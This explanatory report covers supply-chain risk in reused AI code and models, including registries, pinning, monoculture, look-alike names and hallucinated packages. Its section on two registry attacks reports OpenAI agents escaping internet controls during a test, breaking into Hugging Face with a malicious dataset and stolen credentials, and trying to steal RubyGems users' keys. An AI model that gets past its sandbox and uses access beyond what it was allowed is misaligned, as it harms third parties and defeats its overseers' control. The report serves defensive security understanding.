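# Reusing AI code and models: standard components, provenance, pinning and supply-chain risk

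## What an AI system is built from, and what "standard" means

An AI system is software that relies on a model for at least part of its work. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Hardly anyone who builds an AI system writes all of it. Builders take a framework from one group, a model from another and a few hundred small packages from people they have never met, then write the comparatively small amount of code that connects them. Engineers call these parts, along with the people and tools behind them, the software supply chain.

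Reuse saves a lot of work, and few companies could afford to train a capable language model of their own. It also creates a security risk, because a fault in a part is passed on to the systems that reuse it. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that openly shared models carry significant risks of this kind and that attackers have already exploited some of them. Here, a "component" is anything that someone makes separately and others reuse, including packages, models, datasets, configuration files and services on somebody else's machines.

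### A document assistant

Two engineers at a hypothetical mid-sized insurer build a document assistant because staff spend too long looking things up in contracts. An employee uploads a contract and types a question, the assistant converts the file to plain text, and a language model answers from that text. The engineers write a few thousand lines of code themselves, and the rest of the system comes from outside the company.

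| Component | What it does in the assistant | Who made it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, a deep-learning framework | Does the arithmetic of running and training models | Researchers at Meta at first; now many firms and volunteers under the PyTorch Foundation | Maintainers with the right to publish releases |
| About 200 Python packages | Read PDF files, handle network traffic, record errors | Companies, universities and individuals, some of them working alone | The owners of each package |
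| An open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family | Summarises contracts | Alibaba's Qwen team | Members of the Qwen account with write access |
| That model's configuration, tokenizer and chat template | Tell the software how to load the model and how to feed it text | The Qwen team | The same account members |
| A fine-tuned variant of the model | Answers questions about legal wording | One developer, under a pseudonym | That developer |
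| A public dataset of contract questions and answers | Gives the variant a last round of training at the insurer | A university research group | Whoever manages the group's account |
| A hosted model | Takes over when the others cannot answer | A commercial AI company | That company, at any moment |

An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run on their own machines, while a hosted model runs on its supplier's machines and customers reach it over the network. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material, in this case legal text.

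The small files in the fourth row are easy to forget. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions and the type of code that should load it. The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, the only form of text a language model can process. The chat template is a short script that arranges the company's instructions and the employee's question in the layout used in the model's training. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces gibberish, and someone who edits the chat template can insert instructions that no employee typed.

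The last column of the table is simplified. The insurer downloads its models from Hugging Face, where an organisation's account has many members. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every member can contribute to the organisation's repositories unless administrators set roles that restrict this. Someone who steals one member's login could therefore change the files published under a large company's name, and so could the site's operator.

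Unlike everything above it in the table, the hosted model can change without any file changing at the insurer. When its supplier alters it, the assistant behaves differently that same afternoon, whereas when Alibaba edits its model files, the insurer keeps running the old ones until its software downloads the files again. Customers can also reach hosted models through an intermediary such as Hugging Face, which offers more than 45,000 models from various suppliers through a single interface. They then rely on both the intermediary and the supplier.

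### The basic terms

A dependency is a component that another component needs in order to run. The insurer's engineers listed perhaps 25 packages in their project, and these are its direct dependencies. Each of the 25 needs other packages, which need others in turn, and the installer fetches them all automatically. The 175 or so packages that arrive this way are transitive dependencies. Nobody at the insurer chose them, and the engineers would recognise few of their names.

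A registry is a public site from which builders download components. PyPI, the Python Package Index, hosts Python packages, and Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Anyone with an account can publish on either. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but no editor reviews models before they are published. Its repositories are folders that keep a history of every change. Because the files can change, a builder who requests a model only by name may get different files in March and in June. Requesting an exact version, which is called pinning, prevents this.

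Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. At two bytes each, eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes. A programmer can read a package's source code and work out what it would do, but nobody can do that with eight billion numbers. Publishing the weights also leaves out much about how they were trained. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, argues that when developers withhold training data and code, their decisions become defaults for everyone downstream, who may be unable to audit the model fully.

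A digest, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the digest, so two people who compute the same digest can be confident that they have the same file. A matching digest does not show whether the file is any good.

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or account approved a particular digest, which links the file to that holder. If the Qwen team signed a model with a serious flaw, the signature would still be valid.

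### How much people reuse

On 30 October 2026, PyPI listed 928,990 projects, with about 22.5 million files and 1.1 million registered users. It had listed 843,286 projects on 3 July, so it gained about 86,000 in under four months. That is roughly twice the pace of 2025, when users created just over 130,000. PyPI (2025) counted 2.56 trillion requests for that year, or 81,000 a second.

Hugging Face holds more items still. The company's own count, in a copy of its documentation from December 2026, was over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, where the chip maker's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company, put its users at more than 18 million and the companies among them at over 200,000. (He gave only 500,000 datasets, which looks like the previous year's number.)

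Most of this material is rarely used. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, that the 200 most downloaded models, about one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reported a similar concentration for January to August 2026, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of downloads and about 86% of models having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Only a few thousand of the three million available models are therefore widely used, and a fault in one of those would affect many people.

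It is difficult to say how far, because download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. theCUBE Research gives it about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or some 7 million a day. These cannot all be people choosing the model, because automated systems download the same file again each time they rebuild or test a program. Hugging Face warns that such systems inflate the download counts of small models.

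Developers also build new models from existing ones, as with the insurer's variant. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 models that people had derived from the Qwen family, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Individuals do much of this work. According to the spring review, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them, like the insurer's pseudonymous developer, compress, adapt and republish models that large laboratories first released.

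### Three meanings of "standard"

Builders often get the security advice to prefer standard components. "Standard" has at least three meanings in this field, and people switch between them without noticing.

In one use, "standard" means a common format or interface that lets parts from different makers fit together. Examples are Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for weights, and GGUF, a format popular with people who run compressed models on ordinary computers. A component can use a standard format and still be obscure. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. The other 28,477 open in the same programs as the official ones, but if they resemble the rest of the registry, most have hardly any users.

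People also call a component standard when nearly everyone uses it, as with PyTorch among frameworks and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 among models of its type. No standards body specified what all-MiniLM-L6-v2 must do or checked that it does it. It became standard because developers built it into their products and left it there. Models this popular tend to be old. According to the AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026.

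In the formal sense, a standard is a written specification that a standards body issues. One example is SPDX, a format for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. The international bodies ISO and IEC published SPDX as a standard in 2021. A Python package could produce SPDX files exactly as the specification requires and still have only a dozen users. Many software projects also publish no bill of materials at all, even though this standard exists.

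A component is vetted when a named party has examined it against stated criteria, and a component can be "standard" in any of the three senses without having been vetted. An SPDX file can follow the specification perfectly and still leave out half the components in the product. A common format can itself be unsafe. Pickle, the Python format that underlies PyTorch's loading of models, allows a file to run code on the machine that opens it. Wide use doesn't show that a component is safe either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes lxyuan/distilbert-student, a model for classifying the sentiment of text, which had more than 655,000 downloads and had been flagged by a public security database for this weakness of pickle files. The paper reports that 449 code repositories referred to the model and that 24 other models had been fine-tuned from it. Hundreds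 of projects therefore referred to a component after a named party had examined it and objected, although a scanner's flag is a warning that can be mistaken and does not prove that the model harmed anyone.

Wide use is still some reason to trust a component, because ten thousand users will usually find and report an ordinary bug sooner than ten will. How much a builder can rely on this depends on the kind of fault.

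### Bugs, attacks and loss of supply

Some faults are accidental. The package that reads the insurer's PDF files might drop the last column of a wide table, so that the assistant quotes the wrong excess on a policy. The university's dataset might contain wrong answers because the students who wrote them misread a clause. An accidental bug is also a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it, for example with a specially made PDF that crashes the reader and takes over the machine.

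Other faults are deliberate. Malware in a package might send the insurer's passwords to a stranger. An attacker might also poison the dataset, corrupting the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. This might create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. For example, an odd phrase in a contract might make the assistant report no exclusions.

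An honest bug and a planted fault can sit in the same component and do the same damage, but testing is more likely to find the honest bug. It appears whenever the circumstances that cause it occur, so the more contracts the insurer tries, the better its chance of finding the bug. Someone who plants a fault chooses the circumstances that trigger it, and will choose ones that a tester is unlikely to try. A thousand correct answers are therefore decent evidence against common bugs but weak evidence against a backdoor. The many users of a popular component are also unlikely to find a backdoor, since none of them is likely to type the trigger by accident.

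A component with no faults can also fail its users by becoming unavailable. The supplier of the hosted model might retire it, raise the price tenfold or close the insurer's account, or a government might order the supplier to stop providing it. Downloaded components are less vulnerable, because weights on the insurer's own disks keep working even if the Qwen account disappears. But the insurer would then get no more corrections, and if it hadn't kept a copy, it would be no better off than with the hosted model.

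Registries are also a source of supply, and they have owners. In December 2026, Nvidia was still aiming to close its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware. Officials at the US Justice Department have been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI models reach their users, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

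## The argument that reuse imports hidden faults

The security argument against reusing other people's components has four premises:

1. A reused component runs with the privileges of the system around it.
2. Its users cannot inspect it fully.
3. Its maker's security controls may be weaker than its users' own.
4. A fault in it reaches everyone who uses it.

If all four premises are true, a builder who adds a component also adds its faults, usually without knowing. The premises give much weaker support to the conclusion people often draw next, that builders should avoid non-standard code.

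### What a component can do once it is running

Privileges are what an operating system allows a program to do, such as reading files, opening network connections or using stored passwords. When the insurer's assistant loads the package that reads PDF files, the package runs in the assistant's process, with the same privileges. It can then read every contract the assistant can read, along with the key to the company's account with the hosted model. The engineers only wanted the package to extract text, but Python has no built-in way to restrict it to that task.

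OpenAI ran into this problem in spring 2026, after attackers put malware into an update of Axios, a JavaScript library that sends requests over the network. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that an automated workflow OpenAI used in signing its Mac applications downloaded the malicious update on 31 March. The library had no role in approving software, but it was running close enough to the signing certificate that the attackers could have stolen the certificate and made fake OpenAI apps look genuine. OpenAI found no unauthorised changes to its published software and no unexpected use of the certificate, but still scheduled the certificate's full revocation for 8 May.

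Builders can reduce this risk by giving components less access. The insurer could run its PDF reader in a separate process with no network access and no passwords, so that malware in the reader would have little to steal and no way to send it out. This takes work and fails if the separation has a flaw, but it is effective for many packages. It helps less with models, because the insurer wants to act on their output. Even without access to files or passwords, a faulty model can do harm if its output leads an employee to believe, wrongly, that a policy has no exclusions.

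### Why reading the source code is not enough

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, and a program called a compiler must translate it into binary instructions before a computer can run it. Many Python packages, including PyTorch, come with some parts already compiled. An engineer who reads the source code for those parts is therefore not reading the binary instructions that the assistant runs.

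In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how much the two can differ. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the compiler for C, the language of Unix, as his example. He built the attack from two harmless tricks.

One is a program that prints its own source code. Students write these as a puzzle, and Thompson pointed out that such a program can contain any amount of extra text.

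The other trick makes a compiler keep information that has been deleted from its source. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the old version to compile each new one. Suppose they want it to accept the symbol \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The resulting binary accepts \v, so they can now change the source to define \v as \v, and it will still compile. The number 11 no longer appears anywhere in the source, but it remains in the binary, and each new binary gets it from the one used to compile it.

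Thompson then altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it inserted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and used the self-printing trick to put both alterations back in. He could now compile this version once, install the binary and delete the alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean compiler source would get a compromised compiler, and using that compiler on the clean login source would produce a login program that let Thompson in.

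A reviewer could read every line of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Taken literally, that favours writing code in-house, but the insurer can do very little with it. Even if its engineers wrote all 200 packages themselves, they would still rely on a compiler, an operating system and a processor made by other people. Thompson said he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels.

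People can detect the attack, though. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes by the programmer thaliaarchi, Thompson carried it out internally, and a colleague noticed because a mistake made the compiler's binary one byte longer each time it compiled itself. David A. Wheeler later set out a general countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. The user compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then runs the resulting compiler on the same source. If the original binary has not been tampered with and the build is repeatable, the final result should match it byte for byte. An attacker could escape this test only by planting the same trick in both compilers.

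So a determined user can check more than Thompson's moral suggests. But two engineers at an insurer won't do this for 200 packages, and they probably won't read the source of most of them either. Few attackers need a method as clever as Thompson's when they can put malware in a package that nobody reads. A model's weights don't even have a readable source text to start from.

### How careful the maker is

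The insurer may have strict rules about passwords and access, but the person who publishes one of the packages it uses, or the registry that distributes it, may have none. RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language as PyPI does for Python, had a serious flaw for most of nine years, by its own estimate.

RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) describes a flaw that could give one person's API key, a long password for use by programs, to someone else. When a package owner signed in with an older version of Ruby's package tool, the site created a key and sent it back. A network of servers that stored copies of the site's responses to speed it up could keep that reply for up to an hour. The next person to sign in through the same server then received the first person's key. These keys never expired and let the holder publish new versions of every package the owner had.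 Ordinary tests missed the flaw because it appeared only when the software requested a compressed reply, as the real Ruby tool does by default.

An outsider, Luke Marshall of Truffle Security, reported the fault on 6 July 2026. RubyGems fixed the cause within three days and later revoked every key of the affected type. It found no sign of misuse, but its logs covered only a small part of the nine years. Anything done with a stolen key would also appear in those logs under the owner's name.

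Control of the registry itself had been in dispute less than a year earlier. In *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*, Ruby Central, which runs the site, reports that an unauthorised person used the root account, which has full control of its cloud hosting, in September 2025. Arko (2025), a former maintainer, says instead that he locked the hosting down as the engineer on call, because a sudden removal of permissions made him fear that attackers had got in. Ruby Central saw no evidence that the event compromised any package. Whoever is right, companies that install Ruby packages could not have told from outside who controlled the hosting that week.

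A defender of reuse can fairly answer that makers often have better controls than users do. Meta and Alibaba employ far more security staff than a mid-sized insurer, and RubyGems does not let anyone overwrite a published release, a rule that many companies do not apply to their own internal software. The premise is only that the maker's controls may be weaker, which is hard to deny, and the insurer usually has no way to find out whether they are.

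### How far a fault spreads

In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack, another widely used open-source library. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that a vulnerability introduced upstream, in a component that others build on, can spread widely and quickly across organisations.

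A fault in a shared component does not necessarily reach everyone who uses it. When attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling hosted models, projects pinned to an exact earlier version did not receive them. An ordinary vulnerability may also sit in a function that a particular user never calls. The assistant's PDF package might mishandle embedded video, for instance, which makes no difference if the engineers have switched that feature off. Reuse also spreads corrections, since thousands of firms can install a repair to a popular package within a day of its release. The premise is therefore better stated as the claim that all users of a component are exposed to its faults until they change or isolate it, though only some of them come to harm.

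### The odds with 200 components

Small risks add up when a system has many parts. Suppose the assistant has 200 packages, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each one in a given year. (The figure is invented for the example.) The chance that one package stays safe is 0.999. If the packages are independent, the chance that all 200 stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.819. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is then

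1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181, or about 18% a year.

For the 25 packages that the engineers chose themselves, the same calculation gives 2.5%, so most of the risk comes from the transitive dependencies. The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance assumed for each package. A chance of 0.01% gives 2% overall, and a chance of 1% gives 87%.

The assumption that packages are compromised independently is weak, because real packages share maintainers, build tools and a registry. An attacker who steals one person's login gets access to everything that person can publish. In the extreme case, a single account controls all 200 packages, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of stealing it in a given year. The chance of at least one compromise falls from 18% to 0.1%, but any compromise then affects all 200 packages. More realistically, 20 maintainers might each control ten packages. With the same risk per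 account, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 2%, and each theft exposes ten packages. If the packages were independent, the chance of ten or more being compromised in one year would be about two in a hundred trillion.

The expected number of compromised packages is 0.2 a year in all these cases. Shared control makes bad years rarer but much worse, so the 18% figure probably overstates how often the insurer will have a problem and badly understates how large the problem could be.

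### Home-made code and monoculture

The main objection to this argument is that writing the code in-house is usually worse. If the insurer's two engineers wrote their own PDF reader, it would have bugs that users of the popular package reported and fixed years ago. PDF is an old and complicated format, and a package with thousands of users has already had to handle most of the strange files that people produce. The insurer's reader would have to handle them for the first time in use, and if one of the engineers left, only one person would still understand the code. Companies rarely publish their private code or its bugs, so it is hard to measure how much worse it is, but the objection is persuasive for anything difficult to write.

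One advantage of home-made code is that an attack on the insurer's private PDF reader works only on the insurer, whereas attackers can try a single attack on a popular component against thousands of companies. This is the basis of the argument against monoculture, a farming term for planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written for a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, applied it to Microsoft's dominance in operating systems. Windley (2003), in *The Cost of Principle*, quotes the report's claim that Microsoft's near-monopoly "itself magnifies security risk", since a single blow could disrupt the infrastructure that depends on it. Geer and his colleagues wanted society to rely less on one system from one vendor. According to EDRi, a digital-rights organisation, Geer lost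 his job at the security firm @stake over the report, and the firm said he had not obtained its approval.

Three years later, Microsoft adopted part of the remedy without giving up market share. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company announced code-scrambling for Windows Vista, and that Geer felt vindicated. The technique places parts of a program at different memory addresses on different machines, so an attack that works on one may crash on another. A common product can therefore have some diversity built in. This helps against attacks that exploit an accidental bug, but not against a malicious update, because every machine installs and runs the update as intended.

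A comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 1,000 firms each write their own component, each with a 5% chance of failing in a year. Now suppose all 1,000 instead use one shared component with a 0.5% chance of failing in a year.

| | 1,000 private components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm has a failure this year | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures per year | 50 | 5 |
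| A typical year | Between about 36 and 64 failures | None |
| A very bad year | About 70 failures | 1,000 failures, once in 200 years on average |

If each failure does the same harm whenever it happens, the shared component does a tenth as much harm on average as the private ones. But failures that happen together can be worse than the same number spread out. If 50 insurers lose their systems at different times over a year, their customers can go elsewhere and there are enough specialists to help with repairs. If 1,000 lose them on the same morning, customers have nowhere else to go and there are too few specialists. Suppose that total harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail in the same year. The private components then cause about 2,550 units of harm a year on average, and the shared one causes 5,000, about twice as much.

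The shared component is the better choice for any single firm in both cases, because it cuts that firm's risk from 5% to 0.5%. But no firm bears the damage that its choice adds to a general failure, so all 1,000 could choose sensibly and still produce an outcome a regulator would want to avoid.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar conflict even when nothing fails. In their model, firms compete for the same job applicants, and each can rank them with its own judgement or with an algorithm that others also use. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgement, the firms together can hire worse people when all of them adopt it, because they then share its mistakes. If most insurers used the same contract model, they might all misread a clause in the same way, and no competitor would notice.

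It is not settled how serious this is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the welfare lost in one kind of hiring market when firms choose for themselves, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. Both papers are about the quality of decisions, so they support the general point about shared errors better than they support any claim about attacks.

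The comparison of the 1,000 firms also assumes that private components fail independently, although engineers at different firms copy the same examples and use the same compilers. It keeps the shared component's risk at 0.5% however popular the component becomes, even though attackers gain far more from a way into 1,000 firms than from a way into one. If attackers' interest raised that risk to 5%, the shared component would have as many expected failures as the private ones, and its failures would all happen on the same day.

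### Two attacks on registries

Registries are the most widely shared components, so they are a good place to look for the general failure that critics of monoculture fear. In 2026, AI agents attacked two registries. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results.

The more serious attack was on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and used these together with flaws in the company's systems to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*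 attributes the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, describes how the agents got in using a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses that let a dataset run code on the machine processing it. The agents then gained control of the underlying machine, collected passwords for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The servers were meant only to read the dataset, but it ran with their privileges, as the first premise of the argument predicts.

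Avcioglu reports that, according to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also reported access to a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications on the site), and it checked its published packages and found them clean.

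Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's later statement that it shipped no unauthorised package does not show that the agents were unable to change one. The company also found no database writes from the machines it examined, but this does not rule out writes from any it did not examine.

The attack on RubyGems came two months earlier and looked strange at the time. On 11 and 12 May, new accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems closed registration for four days and removed over 500 of them. The security firm Socket, quoted in The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), found that many had hardly any downloads and did not seem designed to infect developers. They fetched public meeting calendars and agendas from London councils' websites and stored them as new packages.

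In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Their evidence came from the packages themselves, hundreds of which had "oai" in their names. It was circumstantial, but OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform. The company said they did so to reach the internet for "benign tasks", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages.

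Kitts and colleagues found that the agents ran code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages. The agents also tried to steal other users' API keys. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, connects those attempts with the caching flaw that RubyGems repaired in July. If he is right, the agents were trying to exploit the flaw on 12 May, almost two months before Marshall reported it.

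Nobody has shown that the agents obtained a key. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says that RubyGems found no evidence of it and that existing users could publish and install packages throughout. OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the attack compromised no existing packages. With a stolen key, the agents could not have rewritten an old release, but they could have published a new version under the owner's name, which would have reached people whose software installs new versions automatically.

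There is no evidence that the attackers altered a published model or package in either case, and neither break-in caused a general failure. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the monoculture argument, in which a break-in at a shared supplier brings down every customer. Rules such as the ban on overwriting releases help keep a registry's problems from reaching its users. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because these agents do not seem to have been trying to poison anything. At RubyGems they were mostly trying to get web pages. An attacker trying to spread malware with the same weekend of access to Hugging Face's internal systems might have produced a very different result.

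### Unvetted code and non-standard code

The four premises apply to a component whether or not it is popular. The insurer's assistant directly uses both PyTorch and the pseudonymous developer's legal model, and the engineers can fully inspect neither. The developer's security is probably weaker than the PyTorch Foundation's, and far fewer people are looking for faults in the legal model. But a fault in PyTorch would affect vastly more companies, which also makes PyTorch a better target for attackers.

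The advice to avoid non-standard code therefore covers only part of the risk. Attackers reached OpenAI through Axios and TanStack, two widely used libraries that the advice would have allowed. The advice would also have ruled out a 50-line package with a dozen users, even though the insurer's engineers had read all of it.

The claim that unvetted reuse is dangerous still stands. Reusing obscure code is a common form of it, and often a bad one, because quite possibly nobody but the author has ever looked at code with so few users. Another form is reusing popular code that everyone assumes somebody else has checked. Vetting cannot give certainty, as Thompson showed, and it covers only the version that somebody examined. An engineer who had read every line of Axios on 30 March would have learned nothing about the update that OpenAI's workflow downloaded the next day.

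## How the wrong component gets chosen

The malicious Axios update came from the genuine Axios project, so OpenAI had chosen the right library but received a bad version. Attackers can often get the same result with less effort by publishing their own component and waiting for people to choose it by mistake. They only need to control a name that someone will request, and don't have to steal anyone's login.

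### From a name to a file

An install command contains little more than a name. The registry returns whatever the name's current owner has published, even if it isn't the project the engineer wanted. On PyPI, a name belongs to whoever registers it first. Neither PyPI nor npm, the main registry for JavaScript, reviews first uploads, as Churilov points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Hugging Face names combine an account and a model, as in openai/privacy-filter. Any other account can publish its own privacy-filter, and only the account name distinguishes the two.

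People confuse names even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Python programs load Pillow, a popular image-handling package, under the name PIL. An engineer who sees that name in code and installs "pil" gets a different package, which *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) lists among the low-quality look-alikes on PyPI.

Attackers exploit this with look-alike, abandoned and invented names. A look-alike name is close enough to a genuine component's name that someone could confuse the two, though a careful reader can catch the mistake. An abandoned name once belonged to a genuine component, but its owner gave it up and a stranger registered it, so a user who types exactly the right name still gets the stranger's files. An invented name is one that a language model produced in error and an attacker then registered, so there is no genuine component to compare it with.

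### A fake OpenAI model

Attackers used look-alike names long before AI coding tools existed, and the same trick works with models. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1,200 documented attacks through confusing package names in six years.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). An insurer might use it to remove names and addresses from thousands of contracts. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake on Hugging Face, under an account called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They changed one part of the instructions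 so that users would download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The script fetched commands from a web page outside the repository, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository.

The fake reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten followed neither pattern. It is unclear how many downloaders were real people.

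Hugging Face removed the repository, but the case shows how little a new component's popularity is worth as evidence. Popularity is a reason to trust a component only if genuine components become popular more often than fakes do, and someone with a few hundred automated accounts can reverse that. Suppose that one new repository in 1,000 is malicious, that 1% of the honest ones reach the trending list on merit, and that attackers can push half of theirs onto it. (These figures are invented for the example.) The malicious share of the trending list is then

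(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%.

An engineer who picked from the list would be almost 50 times as likely to get malware as one who picked a new repository at random. Several years of use in other people's published code is better evidence, because an attacker would need that long to fake it.

### Names that change hands

Suppose the pseudonymous developer who made the insurer's legal model joins a company and moves the model to the company's Hugging Face account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's software keeps working without changes. The developer then deletes the old account, which makes its name available again. If a stranger registers that name and uploads a model under the old model's name, the redirect stops working and the insurer's next download is the stranger's model.

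Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this weakness in 2025 and called it model namespace reuse. The term also covers the simpler case in which an author deletes an account without moving the models. Downloads then fail, which at least warns users. But if an attacker takes the name before anyone acts on the warning, downloads start working again, and engineers may think the fault has fixed itself.

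Unit 42 tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose model catalogues include many models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. Deploying the model through the service gave them access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure they got the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which could be a first step into the customer's other systems. They removed the code afterwards.

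These were demonstrations by researchers, and Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. The catalogue had shown a green tick beside the affected models to indicate that Google had verified they could be deployed on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily have thought it meant Google had verified the author. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Some of these names were in default settings and example notebooks, where an engineer checking for dependencies would probably not look.

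### Names that language models invent

A language model that writes code also suggests the packages the code needs, and some of them do not exist. An attacker who finds out which names a model tends to invent can register packages under those names and wait for the model's users to install them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term for this, "slopsquatting".

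Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models popular questions from Stack Overflow and coding tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, which produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected the install commands in each sample, asked the model which packages the code needed, and compared the names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million packages named, 440,445 did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The true number was probably higher, since an invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real.

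An attacker needs invented names that recur, and many do. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never reappeared.

The models in that study are now outdated, so its rates are weak evidence about current tools. Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

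| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, tested in April 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Share of named packages that did not exist | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6% to 5.0% |
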